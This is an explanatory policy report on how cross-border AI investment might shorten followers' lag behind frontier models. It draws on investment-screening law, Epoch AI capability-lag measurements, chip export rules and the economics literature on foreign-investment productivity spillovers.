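# Does cross-border investment spread frontier AI capabilities, and how fast?

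## What a cross-border AI deal can carry, and how to estimate its effect

In a cross-border AI investment, a company, fund or state buys all or part of an AI business in another country, or founds one there, alone or with a local partner. Governments watch these deals more closely than foreign investment in hotels or shops because they suspect that the deals transfer technical ability as well as money. Someone who has to approve or block a deal needs at least a rough idea of whether it would transfer that ability and how much time the recipient would save.

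The effect of a cross-border AI deal is naturally measured in months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a follower is a company or country whose best models are less capable. The follower's lag is the number of months it takes to reach a given capability level after frontier models first reach it. A deal spreads frontier AI to the extent that it shortens this lag by more than the follower would have managed alone.

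The United States has restricted its own investors on this theory since January 2, 2025. They must notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese semiconductor and AI firms and may not make others. Congress wrote the program into statute in December 2025 and extended it to more technologies and countries. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) is the proposed rule that would carry out the new law. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote Craig Singleton, a think-tank fellow, on the program's premise that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can.

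Beijing acts on the same premise about its own technology. In December 2025 the American company Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders whose software agent browses the web and writes reports on its own. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Beijing blocked the purchase on national security grounds, although the start-up had already rebranded itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. By August 2026, Manus was leaving Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. Chinese rules in force since June 1, 2026 cover more than money. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) lists sending technical experts abroad, overseas training programs and cross-border staffing among their targets.

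Two governments have acted on this belief, but that doesn't show it is true. The American program is also small so far, with about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to the Treasury Department. That count leaves out any deals investors dropped because of the rules.

### The parts of capability

A cross-border AI deal can move six things separately: model weights, training know-how, skilled people, compute, access to a running model, and money. "Capability" is therefore too broad a term for what a contract transfers.

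Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 21 minutes and a 1-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) of the research organization RAND observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the new holder can then run and adapt the model without doing its own research. It can also work out some of the training methods from the weights.

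Owners of closed models guard their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Stolen weights also lose value over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a hypothetical in which training compute stalls at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the compute companies use to run models grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the training cost, which falls about fourfold a year, and the thief would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model at scale.

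Training know-how is the data, code, methods and experience that a developer needs to make the next model. Much of it exists only in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the methods "algorithmic insights" and stress that they vary widely in size. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Unlike weights, which give the recipient one model, know-how improves every model the recipient trains afterwards, provided it has the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

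*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that technology specific to one developer changes the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61 times. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for fixed performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that pace, making up a 61-fold difference without the developer's know-how would take almost six halvings, or close to four years. This extreme value is a poor guide to an ordinary deal, since it assumes the widest gap between developers and a recipient who can use everything at once. But it shows why know-how belongs among the things that take years to learn, even if single pieces of it can be shared across a border in a phone call.

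Unwritten knowledge moves fastest through skilled people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) noted that frontier developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, so efficiency methods spread mainly through employees who changed companies. When a researcher leaves, the old employer loses that person, whereas it would keep its copy of a shared file. One researcher also seldom knows a whole pipeline.

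Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run models, cannot be copied. Someone has to buy, house and power it, or rent it from an owner who has. It may still matter most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that frontier compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, compared with 7.5 for shared improvements in algorithms. If that is right, a follower that receives excellent methods but no chips will make good, cheap models and stay behind the frontier. Money then matters a great deal where the recipient can spend it on compute, and very little where export controls or chip shortages prevent that.

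Access to a running model can begin the same day as the deal. The customer can then use the model's capabilities without possessing the model, and can train a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Investment can also end this access. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars firms from using Anthropic's models if companies from unsupported regions such as China own more than 50 percent of them, wherever the firms operate. A Singapore software company would therefore lose access if a Chinese company bought a majority stake in it.

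### Deal types and the rights inside them

Four kinds of deal cover most cases.

| Deal | What it is | What it tends to convey |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | A shareholding too small to control the company | Money for the company; anything else depends on the rights attached |
| Joint venture | A company that two or more parent firms own together | Licenses, staff from both parents, shared daily work |
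| Acquisition | The purchase of control over an existing company | Everything the target owns, plus those employees who stay |
| Research lab abroad | A lab that a company founds and staffs in another country | The founder's tools and methods, in the hands of local recruits |

The percentage of shares an investor buys is a poor guide to what a deal transfers. American law on inbound investment identifies useful things to look at instead. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) distinguishes deals that could give a foreigner control from non-controlling deals that carry particular rights. FindLaw's *Covered investment* reproduces the list of those rights for businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The first is access to material nonpublic technical information.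 The second is a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to attend as an observer. The third is a say, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about matters such as the development or release of critical technology.

In one of the regulation's examples, an investor who buys 4 percent of a firm and receives the source code of its pipeline control system has obtained technical information. In another, an investor buys 5 percent of a firm that is developing a critical technology, but learning only that the firm has finished a prototype does not count as obtaining technical information. *Specific clarification for investment funds*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows a foreign limited partner to sit on a fund's advisory committee without bringing the investment under review, if the fund meets certain conditions.

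Two further rights matter for AI. A license lets the investor use technology that the company keeps, and a staff exchange lets the investor's engineers work alongside the company's. A license can set different terms for different kinds of technology, as the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI show. Both firms are American, but the public terms are unusually detailed. In October 2025, when Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 percent, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last only through 2030, or until an expert panel verified artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) if that came sooner. Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which did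 not count as research.

Microsoft holds several entitlements, with at least two expiry dates. The contract changed again within six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and did not mention the research methods. An estimate based on Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI would miss nearly all of these details.

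### Who learns from whom

A follower that invests in a frontier company may learn from it. Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, tested this with data on 344 companies from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. They compared the technology class of a country's first investment with a similar class in which that country never invested. Patent applications from the investing country rose 17 percent more in the first class, and citations to patents in that class rose 31 percent more. The two classes had moved together for the five years before the investment, which makes it more plausible that the investment caused the difference.

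This evidence does not prove that the investment caused the learning. A country that has just become interested in robotics will invest in robotics start-ups and file robotics patents, and Akcigit and colleagues call their results correlations. Their data also stop well before today's language models, whose makers publish little, and patents are hard to convert into months of lag.

When a company or fund from a frontier country invests in a country behind the frontier, the host country may learn from it. American officials restrict outbound investment out of concern about this learning, including the help that comes with the money. An experienced investor can offer managerial help, introductions to recruits and a reputation that attracts the next investor. A frontier company can also spread its methods by founding a research lab abroad, where local staff learn them on the job.

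Knowledge can flow to the investor as well as to the company receiving the money. In the Manus case, American money went to a start-up with Chinese roots, and the technology Beijing wanted to protect would have gone to the American buyer. So analysts should examine what each side learns in every deal.

Some of that learning is technology transfer, in which the owner deliberately passes on technology, by contract or under pressure. It is called forced technology transfer when a government makes it a condition of market access or approval. The rest is spillover, in which technology reaches others without anyone selling or giving it to them, as when an engineer changes jobs. Spillovers don't appear in a contract. Akcigit and colleagues found signs of learning both in the investing firms and in other firms from the same country that were not party to the deals.

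Either way, the recipient needs absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what reaches it. A training recipe is little use to a firm without engineers who can follow it. A firm that already trains large models may need only the details it lacks.

Investment rules are one instrument of nonproliferation-style governance, which aims to keep a dangerous technology in few hands by controlling its inputs, its transfers and its holders. The model is nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-armed states, the other members renounce such weapons and accept inspections, and supplier countries restrict exports of nuclear material and equipment. For AI, the equivalent controls would apply to chips, to the movement of weights, know-how and staff, and to the companies that hold frontier models. Investment screening mostly addresses the second of these. The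 analogy is weakest for model weights and anything else that, unlike enriched uranium, can easily be copied over a network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether wide diffusion or tight control of AI methods is better.

### The procedure

An estimate for a particular deal takes six steps, in this order.

1. List what the contract conveys. Go through the six parts of capability and write down who receives each one, from what date and until when. Put likely spillovers, such as staff who may leave, on a separate list, because they need different evidence.

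2. Set the baseline, which is how fast the recipient would have caught up without the deal. Followers also learn from published weights, distillation, hiring and their own research, and measured lags show how quickly. For each item on the list, ask whether the recipient would soon have discovered it independently and whether something better will soon replace it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an insight's shelf life and say it can be a few weeks or several years. A method that the follower would have found in three months can save it three months at most.

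3. Take starting values for size and delay from past evidence. Research on foreign investment in other industries is the main supply, since nobody has a long record of AI deals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify what the loss of a particular insight would cost, so there is no ready-made figure to borrow from them.

4. Adjust for the type of deal. A passive stake without information rights should pull the know-how estimate close to zero and leave the money to consider. An acquisition should push it up, with a deduction for employees who quit. Absorptive capacity and access to compute belong in this step as well.

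5. Calculate the months that the deal saves against the baseline, using a low and a high value for every uncertain input. The formula itself is short. A range of one to nine months is more honest than a single figure of five, and if the whole range lies below what would change the decision, the analyst can stop there.

6. Choose a control that fits the channel. If an observer seat accounts for most of the estimate, remove the seat and let the money through. If the risk lies in staff exchange or in research rights that run for years, shorten them or take them out. Screening laws allow some of these conditions and miss others. Where the money itself does the work, because the recipient will spend it on chips, contract terms about information will not help, and the choice is between limiting the sum and accepting the effect.

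## How far followers trail, and how the gap closes without investment

The best guide to the baseline is how long followers have taken to catch up so far. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, regularly estimates this lag from test results. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of the choices of method behind that figure change it by two or three months, which is as much as many deals could change the lag itself.

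### From benchmark scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. It stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several of them. If the same models score 90 percent on a school mathematics test and 20 percent on a research mathematics test, the research test is harder, and success on it raises a model's index value more.

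For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links the index to the score a model should get. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with C. If D is 140 and a is 0.2, a model at 130 should score about 12 percent, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, and a model at 150 about 88 percent.

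Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch recalculates all other scores as it adds benchmarks, so a model's score can shift by a point or two between publications.

The conversion to months takes four steps.

1. Pick a day and take the index score of the follower's best model on that day.
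2. Go back to the last date on which the best frontier model scored the same or worse.
3. Count the months between the two dates.
4. Repeat this for every day in the period and average the results.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data when it was released on April 20, 2026. The American frontier had stood at about 150 since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and it passed 151.6 on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at release. By May 28 it was 191 days behind, because the lag grows daily until the follower releases a better model. The average lag therefore depends on how often followers release models as well as on how good the models are.

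In the first five months of 2026, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the frontier by four or six months, depending on how ties are counted. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. The lag was four months when an open-weight model counted as level with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. It was six months when Epoch required a higher score outright. Six months is the better figure, because a model that comes out ahead in one recalculation in twenty has not caught up in the ordinary sense. As a rough check, the average gap was 8 index points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals almost seven months of progress.

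### The measured lags

Hacking ability is measured separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI built a cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, has the newest results.

| Comparison | Capability | Period or date | Lag in months | Source |
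|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models | General | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without ties | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Cyber | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
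| Open-weight behind closed models | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Chinese models took 14 months to pass GPT-4 (March 2023 to May 2024), and this is the top of the Chinese range.

Open-weight models trailed by three months and Chinese models by seven, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason for the difference is that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model, matched the best closed model for a time in 2024, which closed the open-weight gap but not the Chinese one. Epoch also used different rules for ties in the two estimates. By spring 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and the two lags measured nearly the same thing. Tom's Hardware's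 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a similar figure from a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

### What the figures leave out

Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. If so, an index built on public results understates the lag.

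AISI's work weakly supports the same conclusion. It gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Long tasks like this are closer to what a government worries about, but AISI has few such simulations and says it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. It found that the model was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less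 capable than the strongest closed American ones.

The index also leaves out models that the leading companies have not released publicly. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Epoch AI judged it a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack.

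Nobody outside the companies knows how large the hidden lead is at a given moment. Two to four months is a reasonable allowance, which would lengthen a six-month public lag to eight to ten months.

### Routes that need no investor

Every measured lag already includes what followers gained through routes other than investment deals, so subtracting those gains from the baseline would count them twice. The routes are still worth examining one by one because a deal may duplicate them and a government may close some of them.

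**Downloadable weights** are the quickest way to close the gap without investment. A company in Brazil or Saudi Arabia can download the best open-weight model the day it is released, and that model matches what closed models could do roughly half a year earlier. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them, but they can keep later models closed. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed.

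**Published research** also spreads quickly, and a follower can gain a lot just from learning that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), on how labs with little compute try to keep up, gives two examples. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from little more than a high-level description. The team's system scored about 80 on the field's main accuracy measure, against AlphaFold's 90, and used perhaps half the computation. The second example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch estimates that R1 took a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

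However, leaders can also copy followers. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, OpenAI can use it, and may gain more from it because it has ten times as many chips. Published research therefore makes a follower more capable without much changing its rank.

**Distillation** favors the follower more clearly, because the leader has less to learn from a weaker model. It also needs little data. DeepSeek's researchers used about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch calculates from the alleged number of exchanges that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models.

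It is harder to establish how much followers gain from distillation. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. Smaller student models also perform worse. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 80 percent, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 29 percent. Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Distilled models can also do well on particular benchmarks and badly elsewhere, and frontier companies can prevent distillation by withholding their best models or choosing their customers.

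*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap, and pointed to the labs' efficient use of the chips they have. Both explanations can be true, and nobody has published a way to separate their effects.

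**Hiring** has the least data. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to a smaller lab brings experience that no paper contains. But the leading labs pay more. Epoch puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Talent therefore looks like a poor substitute for compute on average, even if one well-chosen recruit could save a lab months on a particular method. No source estimates how much time such a recruit saves.

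**Theft** would close the gap most abruptly, since stolen weights could cut the lag to almost nothing overnight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case involving weights, and theft of methods would be even harder to detect. Theft belongs in an estimate as a separate scenario with a stated probability, because including it in the average would hide that the probability is a guess.

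### Why chips limit the rest

Followers can also narrow the gap without an investor by renting or smuggling compute, and their compute determines how much they can gain from the other routes. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

A follower needs compute and time to use the weights or methods it obtains. To run downloaded or stolen weights, it has to hold them in the memory of its chips. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would fill about 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a company that serves millions of people needs many copies. To use a copied method, a lab has to find out whether it works at its own scale. Most compute at AI companies goes to such experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on them than on their final training runs, so copying has not freed them from this expense. The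 lab then has to train its model, and if that takes three months, the frontier rises another 3.5 index points in the meantime.

Distillation has the same problem. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower has to build and run the practice environments itself.

The counterargument is that followers with few chips have done remarkably well. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, and it scores 148 on the index against GPT-4's 126. Scarcity may even help, by giving labs more reason to take risks on methods that save compute. But Kimi K2.5 came out almost three years after GPT-4. Compared with GPT-5, released less than six months before it, Kimi K2.5 used roughly a tenth of the compute and scored lower.

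If algorithmic progress keeps halving compute needs every eight months, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute and a budget that never grew would need roughly 27 months to match today's frontier. The measured lags are four to seven months. Growing budgets must account for part of the difference, and downloads, copying and distillation presumably account for much of the rest. Epoch thinks the capability gap has stayed about the same size in recent years because the compute gap has, and that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

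Chinese labs could not lawfully import the best Nvidia chips, but they could pay to use them in data centers in other countries. The United States has now restricted this too. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through third countries. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

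The rule applies to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself operates. If a Chinese buyer acquires a Singapore AI company, the company could therefore lose access to the rented chips that made it worth buying.

Little is known about how much compute flowed this way. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the practice but does not indicate its size. The Information has separately reported that one business relationship enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That figure suggests the scale of the money, but not how many chips reached frontier labs or by what route.

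The rule took effect too recently to show in the measured lags, but a hypothetical case suggests how large its effect could be. A Chinese lab that releases a major model every six months is, on average, three months past its latest release. If losing its overseas data centers doubled the interval to twelve months, that average would rise to six months. The lab's average lag would therefore grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. Other Chinese labs would fill some of the gap with their own releases, unless they lost the same data centers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the Chinese lag could be as long as nine months, which is consistent with this estimate.

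### The baseline for a deal

A sensible baseline for December 2026 is that a leading Chinese developer trails the frontier by seven months, with a range of four to ten. The low estimate counts a statistical tie as catching up and assumes that American companies have no stronger unreleased models. The high estimate allows for either such models or an effective chip rule, but not the full effect of both. The latest measurement of the lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, and unreleased models could make that lag longer too.

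Followers outside China need a separate estimate. Mistral, the leading French developer, released its Medium 3 model in May 2025 with a score of 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level in September 2024, so Mistral was about eight months behind. One model from one company is weak evidence, but it is a better guide than the Chinese average. For a company that only wants to use AI, not train it, the baseline is the best model it can download. A license to a closed model adds capability only to the extent that the model is better than the free one.

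The baseline lag also limits how much time a deal can save. If the lag is seven months, immediate access to frontier weights saves at most seven months, and access to seven-month-old weights saves nothing. Training know-how saves less because the recipient still has to train a model. If that run takes three months and begins on the day of the deal, the know-how saves at most four months. If the chip rule lengthened the lag to ten months, the same know-how could save up to seven, provided the recipient still had the chips for the run.

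## How much technology foreign investment spreads in other industries

After setting a baseline, an analyst needs a starting estimate of how much a deal adds to it. The longest record comes from manufacturing, where economists have tested since the 1970s whether domestic firms become more productive when foreign companies build or buy factories in the same country. On average, the foreign companies' local suppliers become more productive, their local customers gain very little, and their direct local competitors gain nothing.

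These figures measure spillovers to firms that the foreign investors did not buy, so they are a poor guide to what the partner in a deal receives under its contract. They belong on the separate list in step 1 of the procedure, next to staff who may leave.

### The standard regression

Most researchers take a survey that follows domestic firms for several years and estimate some version of one equation, which Havranek and Irsova (2011), in *Which Foreigners Are Worth Wooing?*, write roughly like this:

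ln Pᵢⱼₜ = h·Horizontalⱼₜ + b·Backwardⱼₜ + f·Forwardⱼₜ + α·Controlsᵢⱼₜ + uᵢⱼₜ

P is the productivity of firm i in industry j in year t. Researchers usually measure it as total factor productivity, the output beyond what the firm's labor, capital and materials would predict. Taking the logarithm (ln) turns the effects into percentages.

- **Horizontal** is foreign presence in the firm's own industry. If a company with half its shares in foreign hands makes 60 percent of the industry's output, and purely domestic firms make the rest, Horizontal is 0.30.
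- **Backward** is foreign presence in the industries that buy from the firm's industry, weighted by how much each one buys. Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, gives the example of a sugar industry that sells half its output to jam makers and half to chocolate makers. If foreigners make no jam but half of the chocolate, Backward is 0.25 for sugar.
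- **Forward** is foreign presence in the industries that sell to the firm's industry, weighted in the same way.
- **Controls** are other influences on productivity, such as how few companies dominate the industry, and **u** is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Economists call the effect on competitors (h) a horizontal spillover and the effects on suppliers (b) and buyers (f) vertical spillovers. If b is 0.3, a rise of 10 percentage points in foreign presence among a firm's customers is associated with a productivity gain of about 3 percent.

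Competitors can copy what they see a foreign company do or hire workers it has trained. Suppliers may get help directly, because a foreign customer wants good parts on time. Javorcik interviewed the managers of a Czech maker of aluminum castings, whose first multinational customer sent staff to the firm for two days a month to improve its quality control. The Czech firm then used the same methods on production lines for other customers.

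The coefficients also pick up effects that have nothing to do with technology. A foreign entrant may take customers away from domestic firms or push them to cut waste, and both change measured productivity. A supplier may also in effect buy the technology from a foreign-owned customer by accepting a lower price for its goods. Few countries record which firms sell to which, so researchers usually use industry averages. A sawmill with no foreign-owned customers still counts as exposed to them if the wood industry as a whole sells to foreign-owned furniture makers.

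### What the country studies found

Most early studies, beginning with Richard Caves's work on Australia in 1974, compared industries and found higher output per worker where foreign companies had a larger share. This suggested that foreign investment spread technology. But multinationals may choose industries that are already productive. They may also drive the weakest domestic firms out of business, which raises the industry's average even if no surviving firm has learned anything. Telling these explanations apart requires data on the same firms over time.

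In *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, Aitken and Harrison followed more than 4,000 Venezuelan firms from 1975 through 1989. The published version, *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?* (1999), reports that plants with foreign shareholders were more productive, though the relationship was robust only for small enterprises. Purely domestic plants became less productive as foreign investment grew. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and any gains went to joint ventures.

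A factory's measured productivity can fall even if it loses no technical knowledge. Suppose a factory needs 40 people for overhead and one more for every 10 units it makes. At 1,000 units, it employs 140 people and makes 7.1 units per person. If a foreign competitor takes a fifth of its sales, it employs 120 people and makes 6.7 units per person, a drop of 7 percent.

Javorcik thought that researchers had been looking in the wrong place, since a multinational has every reason to keep its methods from competitors and good reason to share them with suppliers. She used Lithuanian data on about 1,900 to 2,700 manufacturing firms a year from 1996 to 2000. A rise of 4 percentage points in foreign presence among an industry's customers went with 15 percent more output from each domestic firm in that industry. She found no robust effect on competitors or buyers. The estimate behind the 15 percent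 is significant only at the 10 percent level, but the supplier effect was positive and significant in all twelve versions of her main test. Gorodnichenko, Svejnar and Terrell (2014), in *When Does FDI Have Positive Spillovers*, got the same pattern from 17 transition economies between 2002 and 2005: consistent gains for suppliers and no consistent effect on anyone else. (FDI is foreign direct investment, which gives the investor a lasting stake in a business abroad.)

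Domestic competitors gain from foreign investment in some rich countries. *Does Inward Foreign Direct Investment Boost the Productivity of Domestic Firms?* (Haskel, Pereira and Slaughter, 2007) found that in British manufacturing from 1973 to 1992, a 10-percentage-point rise in foreign presence in an industry raised the productivity of its domestic plants by about 0.5 percent. Keller and Yeaple (2009) found a positive and highly significant effect on competitors' productivity in American manufacturing between 1987 and 1996. Unlike most studies, theirs accounted for multinationals being active in more than one industry.

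Urata and Baek (2025), in *Technology Spillover and Absorptive Capacity of Firms and Countries*, suggest that the results differ because strong foreign entrants take the market from domestic firms in developing countries, while in developed countries what domestic firms learn tends to outweigh the sales they lose. This explanation fits the results for Venezuela and Britain. It also fits a study they cite of China from 1998 to 2007, which found that competitors lost and suppliers gained.

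### Pooling thousands of estimates

Havranek and Irsova's meta-analysis, *Which Foreigners Are Worth Wooing?*, pools 3,626 estimates from 57 studies of 47 countries to find the average effect and why results differ. Taken at face value, the estimates for suppliers average 0.41, meaning that productivity rises about 4 percent for every 10-percentage-point increase in foreign presence.

That average could be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of authors and journals to publish positive and significant results and leave the others in a drawer. Havranek and Irsova test for it with this relation:

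e = e₀ + β × SE + v

Here e is a reported estimate, SE is its standard error (a measure of its imprecision), e₀ is the true effect, β is the strength of the bias and v is random error. Without bias, imprecise estimates should fall above and below the true effect equally often, so β should be near zero. If the true effect is zero and researchers report only positive, significant results, β approaches 2, because an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant.

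The seven studies from leading journals had an average supplier effect of 1.14. Their β, which measures publication bias, was 1.1 or 2.0, depending on the statistical method, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero after correcting for that bias. A reader who relied on the best-known journals would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect. Across all 57 studies there was no detectable bias, mainly because about half are unpublished, such as working papers and dissertations. Unpublished papers reported an average supplier effect of 0.22, compared with 0.88 in journal articles.

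Havranek and Irsova prefer the most comparable firm-level studies for estimating the size of the effects. After the correction, a 10-percentage-point increase in foreign presence is associated with productivity gains of 3 percent for suppliers and 0.7 percent for buyers, with no effect on competitors. On the same scale, Javorcik's result for Lithuania is about ten times the corrected average for suppliers.

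They also estimate what an ideal study would find if it used Javorcik's methods and recent data and got the highest marks for quality. This "best-practice" estimate for suppliers is 11 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 14. It falls to about 7 percent with average marks for quality, to 6 percent if the data are also average, and almost to zero if the methods are average too. One of the quality marks is publication in a refereed journal, which alone adds almost 3 percentage points, even though their own results show that journals favor large effects. So 3 percent is the safer central value, with 11 percent as a high estimate.

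Havranek and Irsova analyzed spillovers to competitors separately in *How to Stir Up FDI Spillovers?* (2011), using 1,205 estimates from 52 studies of 45 countries. The average estimate was −0.002, and weighting by precision raised it only to 0.017. They found no publication bias. *A Meta-Analysis of FDI and Productivity Spillovers in Developing Countries*, by Demena and van Bergeijk, did find bias in 1,450 estimates for competitors from 31 developing countries. The samples differ, since Havranek and Irsova included only studies published after 2000 that also measured vertical spillovers. Bias toward positive results would mean the true effect on competitors is smaller than reported.

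An average effect of zero can hide large positive and negative effects. In *Taking stock of firm-level and country-level benefits from foreign direct investment*, Bruno, Campos and Estrin (2018) gathered 565 firm-level estimates for emerging economies. Of these, 44 percent were significantly positive, 12 percent were significantly negative, and 44 percent were insignificant. Studies that compare whole countries found effects at least six times larger, but they are weaker evidence because investors also go where growth is already strong.

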